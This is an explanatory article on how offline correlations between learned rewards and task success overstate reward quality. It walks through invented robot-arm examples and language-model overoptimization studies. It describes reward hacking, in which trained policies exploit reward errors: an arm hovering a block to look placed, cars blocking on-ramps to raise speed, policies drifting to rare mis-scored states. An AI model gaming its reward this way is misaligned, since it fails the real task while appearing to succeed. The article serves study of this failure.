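# Why a learned reward's offline correlation with task success can mislead once a policy is optimized

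## What an offline correlation check measures

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the score. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so developers fit one, called a learned reward, to data such as human ratings or videos of people doing the task. Before training a controller with the learned reward, developers often use it to score existing recordings and measure how closely the scores follow real success at the task. This measurement is the offline correlation check, called "offline" because it needs no new behaviour.

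In this invented example, a robot arm has to pick up a wooden block and leave it inside a square painted on the table. The learned reward is a progress score between 0 and 1 that a neural network outputs from an overhead camera's picture. The developers care about whether the block ends up resting in the square, so the task metric is how often it does.

### Policies, returns and occupancy

At each time step, the arm and block are in some state (joint angles, gripper open or shut, position of the block), and the controller picks an action, which is a command to the motors. It picks according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each state s and action a.

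Comparing two policies takes one number for each, the return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a normalised version:

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, the expectation averages over the runs that π produces, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front turns the weighted sum of rewards into a weighted average.

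The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time:

$$\mu_\pi(s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The indicator equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. At any tick exactly one pair has an indicator of 1, so the reward at that tick equals the sum, over all pairs, of R(s, a) times the indicator. Put that sum into the formula for the return, pull R(s, a) out of the expectation, and the factor that remains beside it is the occupancy measure:

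$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s, a)\, R(s, a)$$

A policy's return is the average reward, weighted by its occupancy measure. Changing the policy changes these weights but not the reward function.

Suppose every state-action pair for the arm falls into one of four situations. The base policy is the mix of a hand-written controller and some human operators that produced the stored recordings. The trained policy is the one an algorithm produces by optimizing to raise the progress score.

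| Situation | Progress score | Task reward | Base policy's time | Trained policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the block | 0.20 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Carrying the block | 0.50 | 0 | 29% | 10% |
| Block at rest in the square | 0.90 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Block held just above the square | 0.95 | 0 | 1% | 80% |

The network's score in the last row is wrong. From overhead, a block held still above the square looks much like a block resting in it, and the network scores the held block slightly higher. With each row weighted by time, the base policy has a return of 0.43 on the progress score and 0.20 on the task, while the trained policy has 0.83 and 0.

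### The check, step by step

The developers start with episodes (complete attempts at the task) from the base policy. Suppose they have 400, none of which they used to fit the reward. The set needs failures as well as successes, because if every attempt succeeds, the task metric never varies and there is no correlation to compute. This is a problem in robotics, where most large public datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by pairing successful videos with instructions for a different task and by cutting other videos off before the task was finished.

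Next the developers run the learned reward on each episode and record its score. They also record the task metric for the same episode, which comes from a simulator, a sensor or a person watching the video. Finally, they summarize the relationship between the two sets of numbers with a single coefficient, for which there are three common choices.

Pearson correlation measures how closely a straight line describes the relation between the columns x and y, on a scale from −1 to 1:

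$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures agreement in order only. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), which trains agents on how well a model recovers the order of video frames, gives it in one line:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Pearson}(\mathrm{rank}(x), \mathrm{rank}(y))$$

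A progress score can place all the good attempts between 0.97 and 0.99 without lowering its Spearman correlation, as long as it ranks them in the right order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the reference judgement. With P as the set of pairs on which the reference has a strict preference:

$$A = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(x_i - x_j) = \mathrm{sign}(y_i - y_j)\big]$$

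Random guessing scores 0.5 on pairwise accuracy and about 0 on the other two measures, so an accuracy of 0.6 is poor even though a correlation of 0.6 would look respectable. Pairwise accuracy is the main measure used to evaluate reward models for language models. A main reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that annotators can pick the better of two answers without anyone having to know the true reward of either.

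### Four things a data point can be

A published correlation coefficient means little unless the reader knows whether each data point is a single moment in an attempt, a whole attempt, a policy or a reward model.

Laidlaw and colleagues correlate the learned reward with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. This tests whether the learned reward is high where the true reward is high in situations the base policy ordinarily encounters. Outside a simulator, the true reward is rarely available at each time step, so robotics researchers often use value-order correlation instead. The benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) computes this as the Spearman correlation between predicted value and elapsed time within a successful attempt. Elapsed time replaces the task metric, and failed attempts are excluded. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, object that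 this measure often fails to detect mistakes a robot makes while progressing steadily through a task, such as knocking over a bowl.

When the unit is the episode, each data point is one attempt, and the check tests whether the reward ranks the better of two attempts higher. Tian and colleagues summed the per-step rewards over each robot video and compared the resulting order with human rankings. On picking up and placing objects, their three reward models reached pairwise accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.42 on 1,000 test instances when its model scored them singly and 0.55 when it judged them in pairs. The coefficient therefore depends on the format of the judgement, even when the data are the same.

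A reward that agrees well with task success at individual moments can still rank whole episodes wrongly. Suppose the reward scores the arm ten times a second. An arm that carries the block in circles for a minute and then drops it collects 0.5 at each of 600 steps, for a total of 300. An arm that places the block in five seconds, after which the recording stops, collects at most 1 at each of 50 steps, for a total of no more than 50. The failed episode therefore gets a much higher total, even though each individual score is reasonable.

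A data point can also be an entire policy or training run, plotted by its average score and its success rate. The correlation then measures how well the reward ranks policies. It tends to be high, because averaging over many episodes removes most of the noise in single judgements. Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation and warn against applying it to individuals. One example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from human judgements. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report that one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with human voters on 66.56% of single comparisons between two answers. When it ranked the 20 language models behind those answers, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.93.

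A correlation across finished training runs can also be mistaken for an offline check, which is done on stored data before training. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robot hands on 1,831 simulated tasks, with a separate policy for each. Part of their reward is a hand-designed term that compares the robot's contacts with an object to a human demonstrator's. If someone correlated that term with task success across the finished runs, every policy in the calculation would already have optimized the reward on its own task. Easy tasks could also raise both the term and task success.

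Finally, each data point can be a reward model, with its offline score on one axis and the success of the policy trained on it on the other. This correlation tests the offline check itself, by measuring whether reward models that score better offline produce better policies. Lee and colleagues took several versions of a robot reward model, measured each one's error on held-out episodes, and trained policies with them on three simulated tasks. Lower error correlated with higher success (r = 0.83). Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the pairwise accuracy of reward models for language models with how much of the attainable improvement each policy achieved. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.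 These coefficients compare reward models with one another, so they don't show how well any single reward agrees with its task. Every reward in such a study could be mediocre and the coefficient could still be 0.83, as long as the less mediocre ones trained better policies.

Gehrmann (2025) notes in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that machine translation researchers, who ran into the same problem, report agreement on individual outputs separately from agreement on the ranking of systems because the two can differ. The experiment by Frick and colleagues shows how confusing them can mislead. They trained a language model against each of nine reward models and had people vote on the results. Pairwise accuracy on single comparisons was the best predictor of those votes. The Spearman correlation over the 20-model ranking, which had reached 0.93, had almost no power to predict them.

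### Weights from one policy, judgement on another

A correlation coefficient computed on stored episodes weights each situation by how often the base policy encountered it (the base policy's occupancy measure). The trained policy's success, however, is an average weighted by how often the trained policy encounters each situation.

For the block-placing arm, the Pearson correlation between progress score and task reward, over state-action pairs weighted by the base policy's time, is 0.85. Most people would be pleased with that. Now suppose somebody repairs the one bad entry and cuts the score for a hovering block from 0.95 to 0. The correlation rises to 0.87. The base policy spends 1% of its time there, so an error that ruins the trained policy is worth two hundredths of a correlation coefficient. (Rare errors are only one of the numerical ways in which a coefficient can flatter a reward.)

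Policy search maximizes return, and nothing in it holds a policy to the base policy's 1%. A policy can get a higher return by moving its time into the last row of the table. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern, in which a correlation holds for the base policy and breaks down under optimization. The correlation could not be computed from the trained policy's own data, because the task reward there is 0 throughout.

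The search might also have settled on putting the block down, which scores 0.90, nearly as high as hovering. A training algorithm that seldom tried hovering might never have found that this mistake scores higher. The outcome depends on the algorithm and how it explores, but the developers' correlation of 0.85 would have been the same in both cases.

### Why developers run the check anyway

The obvious alternative is to train a policy on the reward and see whether the policy succeeds. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Cost limited them to nine reward models, and comparing the nine resulting language models took 12,190 human votes over six days. With a physical arm, every training run also ties up hardware and requires someone to reset the block. Stored episodes can be reused without running the arm again, so a team with twenty candidate rewards can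 score them all on the same 400 recordings and train policies on the best two or three.

Wen and colleagues point to a second drawback of judging a reward by the policy trained on it. If the policy turns out badly, developers cannot tell whether the reward or the optimization was at fault. An offline check involves no optimization, so a bad result points to the reward or the data. Lee and colleagues also provide some direct evidence for the check, concluding from their 0.83 that accuracy on held-out episodes is "an effective signal" of how well a reward will train a policy.

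The check does catch a reward that fails to track the task on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme case of a reward equal to the true one with its sign reversed. Optimizing it would certainly make things worse, but they would not call that reward hacking, because the function was never a reasonable proxy for the goal. Its correlation of −1 on stored data makes the fault obvious. More ordinary faults are also detectable. If the progress network has learned to follow daylight from the laboratory window, or a software update has swapped the two camera feeds, the correlation over 400 mixed episodes will probably be near zero. The developers can then fix the reward before the arm moves.

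## Statistical reasons the correlation overstates reward quality

For the block-placing arm, a single wrong score reduced the trained policy's success to zero even though the correlation was 0.85. Rare errors like this are one of six reasons a correlation can make a reward look better than it is. Some only lead developers to expect too large a gain from training, while others can leave the policy worse than the base policy. A small numerical example can reproduce each one.

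### Rare states carry almost no weight

Take a world with three states, in which a policy can stay wherever it likes.

| State | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.4995 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.4995 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 0.001 |

Under the base policy the proxy averages 0.003 and the true reward −0.003. The covariance is the average product of the two rewards minus the product of their averages, and both variances come to 1.007991, so

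$$r = \frac{0.4995 + 0.4995 - 0.009 + 0.000009}{1.007991} \approx 0.98$$

The policy with the highest proxy reward stays in C, where the proxy reward is 3 and the true reward is −3. A policy that splits its time evenly between A and C has an average proxy reward of 2 and an average true reward of −1. Its data consist of two points on a downward-sloping line, (1, 1) and (3, −3), so its on-policy correlation is −1.

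Let p be the share of time the base policy spends in C, with A and B dividing the rest equally. The correlation then simplifies to

$$r = \frac{1-9p}{1+9p}$$

With p at 1% the correlation is still 0.83, and it reaches zero only when the base policy spends a ninth of its time in C. The reward is equally bad in all these cases. Pairwise accuracy is no better at revealing the problem, since at the original frequencies the proxy correctly orders 99.6% of the pairs with a strict preference. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a proxy, under which the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never enters.

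The harm depends on how strongly the learned reward is optimized. A reinforcement learning algorithm that finds C can settle on it permanently. Best-of-n sampling can select C only if the base policy produces it in at least one of n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance that C is among them | Expected true reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.003 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.96 |
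| 100 | 9.5% | 0.62 |
| 288 | 25% | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.53 |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a reward's errors lie within the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs, they can change the result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. Here δ is 0.001 and the range is 4, so with ten draws the error about C can lower the result by at most 0.04. A rare error can therefore turn a gain from optimization into a loss, but a search over only a few outputs may never encounter it.

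### A finite dataset can miss the rare state

The correlation of 0.98 is calculated from the base policy's exact frequencies, but in practice developers have only a sample. The probability that C never appears in 1,000 independent draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case the data contain only A and B, and the measured correlation is exactly 1. One visit to C lowers it to about 0.98, and two visits to about 0.96. Roughly 92% of datasets would contain at most two visits, so few teams would see a correlation low enough to worry them.

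It takes about 3,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of seeing C at least once. Successive moments in a recording are similar, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent draws. If the arm enters C only after a mishap that happens in one attempt out of 1,000, there is a 67% chance that none of 400 recordings shows the mishap, even if together they contain 100,000 state-action pairs. Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for language models. They argue that no finite pool of answers can guarantee that best-of-n keeps improving once n exceeds the size of the pool, because a defect too rare to appear in the pool doesn't affect the measured curve.

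Sampling error can raise or lower a measured correlation, but choosing the candidate reward with the highest correlation favors errors that raise it. For roughly normal data, the standard error of a correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, which is 0.11 for 50 recordings and a true correlation of 0.5. Suppose a team tests twenty rewards that all have this true correlation, with independent sampling errors. The highest of twenty normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reward will show a correlation of about 0.7. On a new set of recordings, its correlation would average about 0.5.

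Sampling error changes the measured correlation but not the reward function, so by itself it only exaggerates the gain developers expect. When it hides a state like C, the loss comes from the reward's mistake in that state, and the sampling error keeps developers from noticing that mistake beforehand.

### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Now suppose that the recordings cover two tasks, and that the arm has a brisk and a careful way of doing each.

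| Task | Way of working | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Brisk | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | Careful | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard | Brisk | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard | Careful | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both columns average 0.5. In each row, the product of the two deviations from that average is 0.12, so the four products sum to 0.48. The squared deviations in each column sum to 0.50, which makes the pooled correlation 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. Within either task the correlation is −1, because the brisk way scores higher and succeeds less often. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Of the 0.48 total, 0.49 comes from the difference between the tasks and −0.01 from the differences within them.

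Policy search can exploit only the within-task value of −0.01, because a policy can change how it works on a task but not how hard the task is. If it learns to always choose the higher-scoring way of working, which is the brisk one, its success rate will fall from 0.50 to 0.45, a loss that pooling the tasks can hide.

Subtracting 0.7 from both scores on the easy task lowers the pooled correlation from 0.96 to −0.14. The search still ends up with the same policy, because the brisk way still scores higher on each task.

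Task difficulty is the usual common cause, because an easy task raises both the score and the success rate whatever the policy does. Episode length can also create a correlation when developers sum a reward over time. Suppose a useless reward gives 0.5 at every step. Successful attempts run for 100 steps, while failed ones stop after 40 because a dropped block ends the recording. The totals are 50 and 20, and their correlation with success is exactly 1. Training a policy on that total would reward longer episodes, whether or not the policy places the block.

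Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect by using GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

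Choosing the judge's favourite answer achieved 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The judge still did better than chance, so pooling exaggerated the gain here but did not reverse it. Part of the shortfall came from coarse scoring rather than an inability to tell good answers from bad, since the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 67% of the pairs. On a simpler choice between two answers, the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when Landesberg had the judge compare them directly.

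A pooled correlation is sometimes the right statistic. Developers who filter a training set keep the best responses across all prompts, so they need scores that are comparable across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score an estimate of its prompt's average, which left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. When they then kept the top 30% of responses, the selected responses were worse for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages had helped select better responses across prompts, even though they are useless for improving an answer to a given prompt.

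### High scores and regression to the mean

Policy search concentrates on high-scoring outputs, and among those the scores vary much less than they do in the full dataset. Let u be the standard deviation of the score in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the full dataset. If the true value rises in a straight line with the score, with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation inside the group is

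$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If both variables are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the true value equals r times the score plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Selecting on the score reduces its standard deviation to u but doesn't change the remainder's variance. The score then explains r²u² of the total variance, which is 1 − r² + r²u², and r′ is the square root of that share.

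If the offline correlation r is 0.8 and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to u = 0.3 times its original value, the correlation r′ among the selected outputs is about 0.37. Keeping only the top 1% of normally distributed scores gives roughly this u. The selected outputs' scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and their true values still average 0.8 × 2.67, or 2.13, standard deviations above theirs. A low on-policy correlation therefore doesn't prove reward hacking, since a narrower range of scores can produce it alone.

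Selecting outputs by a proxy reward yields less true value than the proxy scores suggest. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true value and independent noise, both normal with mean zero, and that their variances are 1 and 0.5625. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is then 0.8. An output that scores 5 on the proxy has an expected true value of 5/1.5625, or 3.2. The other 1.8 is expected noise, because high scorers are disproportionately outputs whose noise happened to be positive. This effect is called regression to the mean. Wen and colleagues use the same model for language-model rewards, and in it the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, here 64%. Under these assumptions, more selection always increases the expected true value, but by less than it increases the proxy score.

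### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

That result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The proxy's score is the true value plus an independent error. An output with score s is then either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s. The probability that it is good depends on how much likelier an error of s − 1 is than an error of s.

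If a score s is the true reward plus an error, and good outputs (true reward 1) and bad outputs (true reward 0) are equally common, the chance that an output with a high score is good depends on the error's distribution. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, a good output is e^(s−½) times as likely as a bad one to receive the score s, and this ratio grows with the score. With a Laplace error of scale 1, the ratio stays at e for scores above 1. With a power-law error whose density is proportional to 1/x⁴ from 1 upwards, the ratio is (s/(s−1))⁴ for scores above 2, which shrinks towards 1 as the score rises. In each case, the chance that the output is good is the ratio divided by the ratio plus 1.

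| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under power-law errors, a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether an output is good or bad, because either kind would need a very large error to score that high. Gui and colleagues prove that the three patterns hold for any bounded true reward with independent errors of these kinds: as n grows, the true reward of the best-of-n pick approaches the best possible value, levels off, or returns to the average of a random draw.

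Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results for true values with no upper limit. They keep only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average true value of the remaining outputs grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that its tail falls off more slowly than any exponential, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to what it was without selection.

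A correlation coefficient doesn't measure how heavy a reward's tail is. In Gui and colleagues' analysis, a higher correlation only delays the point at which heavy-tailed scores stop being informative. As a rough rule for bounded goals and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest selecting no smaller a top fraction than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation. That is nearly half of all candidates for r = 0.9 and 14% for r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is pessimistic when the true value also follows a power law, since the proxy then becomes unreliable only at much smaller fractions. If the true value's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy remains an excellent guide even among the highest-scoring candidates.

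Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward do not, on their own, make a policy worse than it was before optimization. If the error is independent of the true value, a better output is always at least as likely to clear a reward threshold as a worse one, so selection cannot favour bad outputs, and the worst outcome is no gain. The policy can get worse only if the errors depend on the true value, and in that case even normally distributed errors can be enough.

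*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through the case of normally distributed scores in which correct answers have the higher mean μ_c and wrong answers the wider spread σ_w. Best-of-n improves at first. Eventually the highest score in the batch almost always belongs to a wrong answer, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

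Take two reward models with a gap of 1 between the means and a spread of 1 for correct answers. One has a spread of 1.5 for wrong answers and the other 1.25. Their pairwise accuracies are 71% and 73%, a difference few developers would care about, but n* is about 7 for one and about 3,000 for the other. (The formula is an approximation for large n, so the 7 is only indicative.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which selecting on a proxy drives the true value towards minus infinity, even though the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true value. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm tested with a wrong estimate of how quickly users become addicted to its content. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the real objective. The setting with the best test score achieved 986 on the real objective,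 while the best setting achieved 56,539. They do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

The limited evidence on the tails of real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them, Starling 7B. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They think that when true quality falls in other researchers' experiments, it is probably because the errors depend on the true value.

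Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the code-writing task. In one of them, picking the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. In these data, ranking accuracy over all the answers, an ordinary offline measure, predicted where limiting n (the number of answers sampled) would help almost as well as a statistic for the top scores did (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance).

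The search method also matters. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually penalize the KL divergence from the base policy, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, a policy could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce an output scoring at least 10,000. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 10 or more, but its true performance would hardly change. If the base policy's rewards follow the power law from the table above, their chance of exceeding 10,000 is one in 10¹², and the new policy's KL divergence from the base is only about 0.02 nats. By comparison, keeping the better of two random samples produces a divergence of 0.19 nats.

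Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of rewards with tails lighter than a power law's, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This rules out the severe form of the problem for these rewards.

### A feature that accompanies success without causing it

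Apart from how often it errs and by how much, a reward can go wrong by depending on a feature that correlated with success only because of how the base policy behaved.

Suppose the operators of the block-placing arm send it back to its home position once the block is in the square, and keep trying if it is not. Out of 400 recordings, 200 are successes. The arm is at home at the end of 190 of the successes and 10 of the failures. An arm is easier to see from overhead than a small block, and the network learns to output 1 when the arm is at home and 0 otherwise. The correlation with success is

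$$r = \frac{190 \times 190 - 10 \times 10}{200 \times 200} = 0.90$$

A policy that moves the arm straight home and ignores the block earns the full reward but never succeeds. Of the recordings that end with the arm at home, 95% are successes, but that figure reflects the operators' habits. Training depends on the success rate when the policy decides to send the arm home. No number of additional recordings from the same operators would reveal that rate, and even with 400,000 the correlation would still be 0.90.

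Whether success stays the same or falls depends on what the policy gives up to produce the feature. If it places blocks as before and adds the trip home, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1 while success stays at 50%. However, discounting favours going straight home without placing the block. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.61 if the arm gets home after 50 steps, but only 0.13 if it places the block first and gets home after 200.

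Laidlaw and colleagues describe two cases of this in simulation, and in both the trained policy ended with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true goal was a short total commute. When people drive normally, free-flowing roads produce both high speeds and short commutes. The trained autonomous cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In a small grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared watered.

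In terms of occupancy, the block-placing arm has moved into a rare situation, in its home position with no block in the square, which made up 10 of the 400 recordings. The causal account adds a guess that the search will move towards the easiest way of producing whatever the reward depends on. It also explains why some rewards of this type work well. A pressure plate under the painted square registers success without causing it, and makes a good reward as long as the arm can press the plate only by putting the block there.

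## Language-model experiments on reward accuracy and the trained policy

Testing whether reward models with better offline scores produce better policies requires optimizing a policy against each one. Several groups have done this with language models for ten or more reward models, and one group has done it for more than a hundred using best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. Better scores usually go with better results under best-of-n sampling. The relationship is weaker under reinforcement learning, and in one set of experiments it reverses among the reward models a developer would consider using.

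### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer from every partly trained policy would cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout.

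The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later decline. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the policy is worse than it was at the start. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles the peak gain and both distances. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

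Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so small and large reward models improved the policy at similar rates early on and differed mainly in when the decline began. A short trial run might not have revealed this difference. Their validation losses did differ, however, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, whether that loss was achieved with more parameters or more data. So within one family of reward models, an offline score can help predict the later decline.

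They attribute the decline mostly to distribution shift, since regression to the mean alone would not make the gold score fall. They argue that optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned "longer is better" from ordinary answers may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The number of training comparisons limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

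$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they give no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of k normally distributed values lies at most σ√(2 log k) above the average. If the gain were strictly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

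The experiments roughly agree. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score under best-of-n closely followed √log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, testing only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers. They used the gold model to find each peak, which developers can't do.

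These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between gold labels and what people want as their work's main limitation, and warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human judges. If both the gold model and the proxy overrate long answers, the policy can become wordier while its gold score rises, and that rise will count as success in the experiment.

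### Ten reward models and 90 comparisons

Wen and colleagues tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They made ten versions of one preference dataset, flipping a different fraction of the labels in each, and trained a reward model on each version, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model every time. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs.

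The two search methods were best-of-n, with n = 1,280, and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the network in small steps so that answers that score higher than expected become more likely. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty.

They call their outcome measure the normalised drop ratio, a confusing name because higher is better:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

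J is the average gold reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized on the proxy, and π* a policy optimized on the gold model with the same settings. The ratio is the share of the achievable gain that comes from optimizing on the proxy. If optimizing on the gold model raises the score from 2 to 6 and optimizing on the proxy raises it to 5, the ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means that optimizing on the proxy made the policy worse.

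Accuracy had a Pearson correlation with outcomes of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so a linear fit on accuracy explains 57% and 41% of the variance in outcomes. Wen and colleagues also tested the choice a developer would make, which is to pick the most accurate reward model. The mean reciprocal rank of the resulting policy (the average of one divided by its rank) was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Always picking the best of the nine policies would score 1, and picking at random would score about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing, but reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies with quite different outcomes.

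Accuracy can mislead partly because it doesn't show whether the gold score will eventually fall. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly dropped as n increased in best-of-n sampling. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the score dropped for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

An appendix lists PPO results for the same ten reward models, again without a KL penalty. The Pearson correlation there is 0.70 and the Spearman correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 in the main results. These gaps give a rough idea of the noise in the coefficients, so differences of 0.1 between conditions deserve little weight. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent experiments would.

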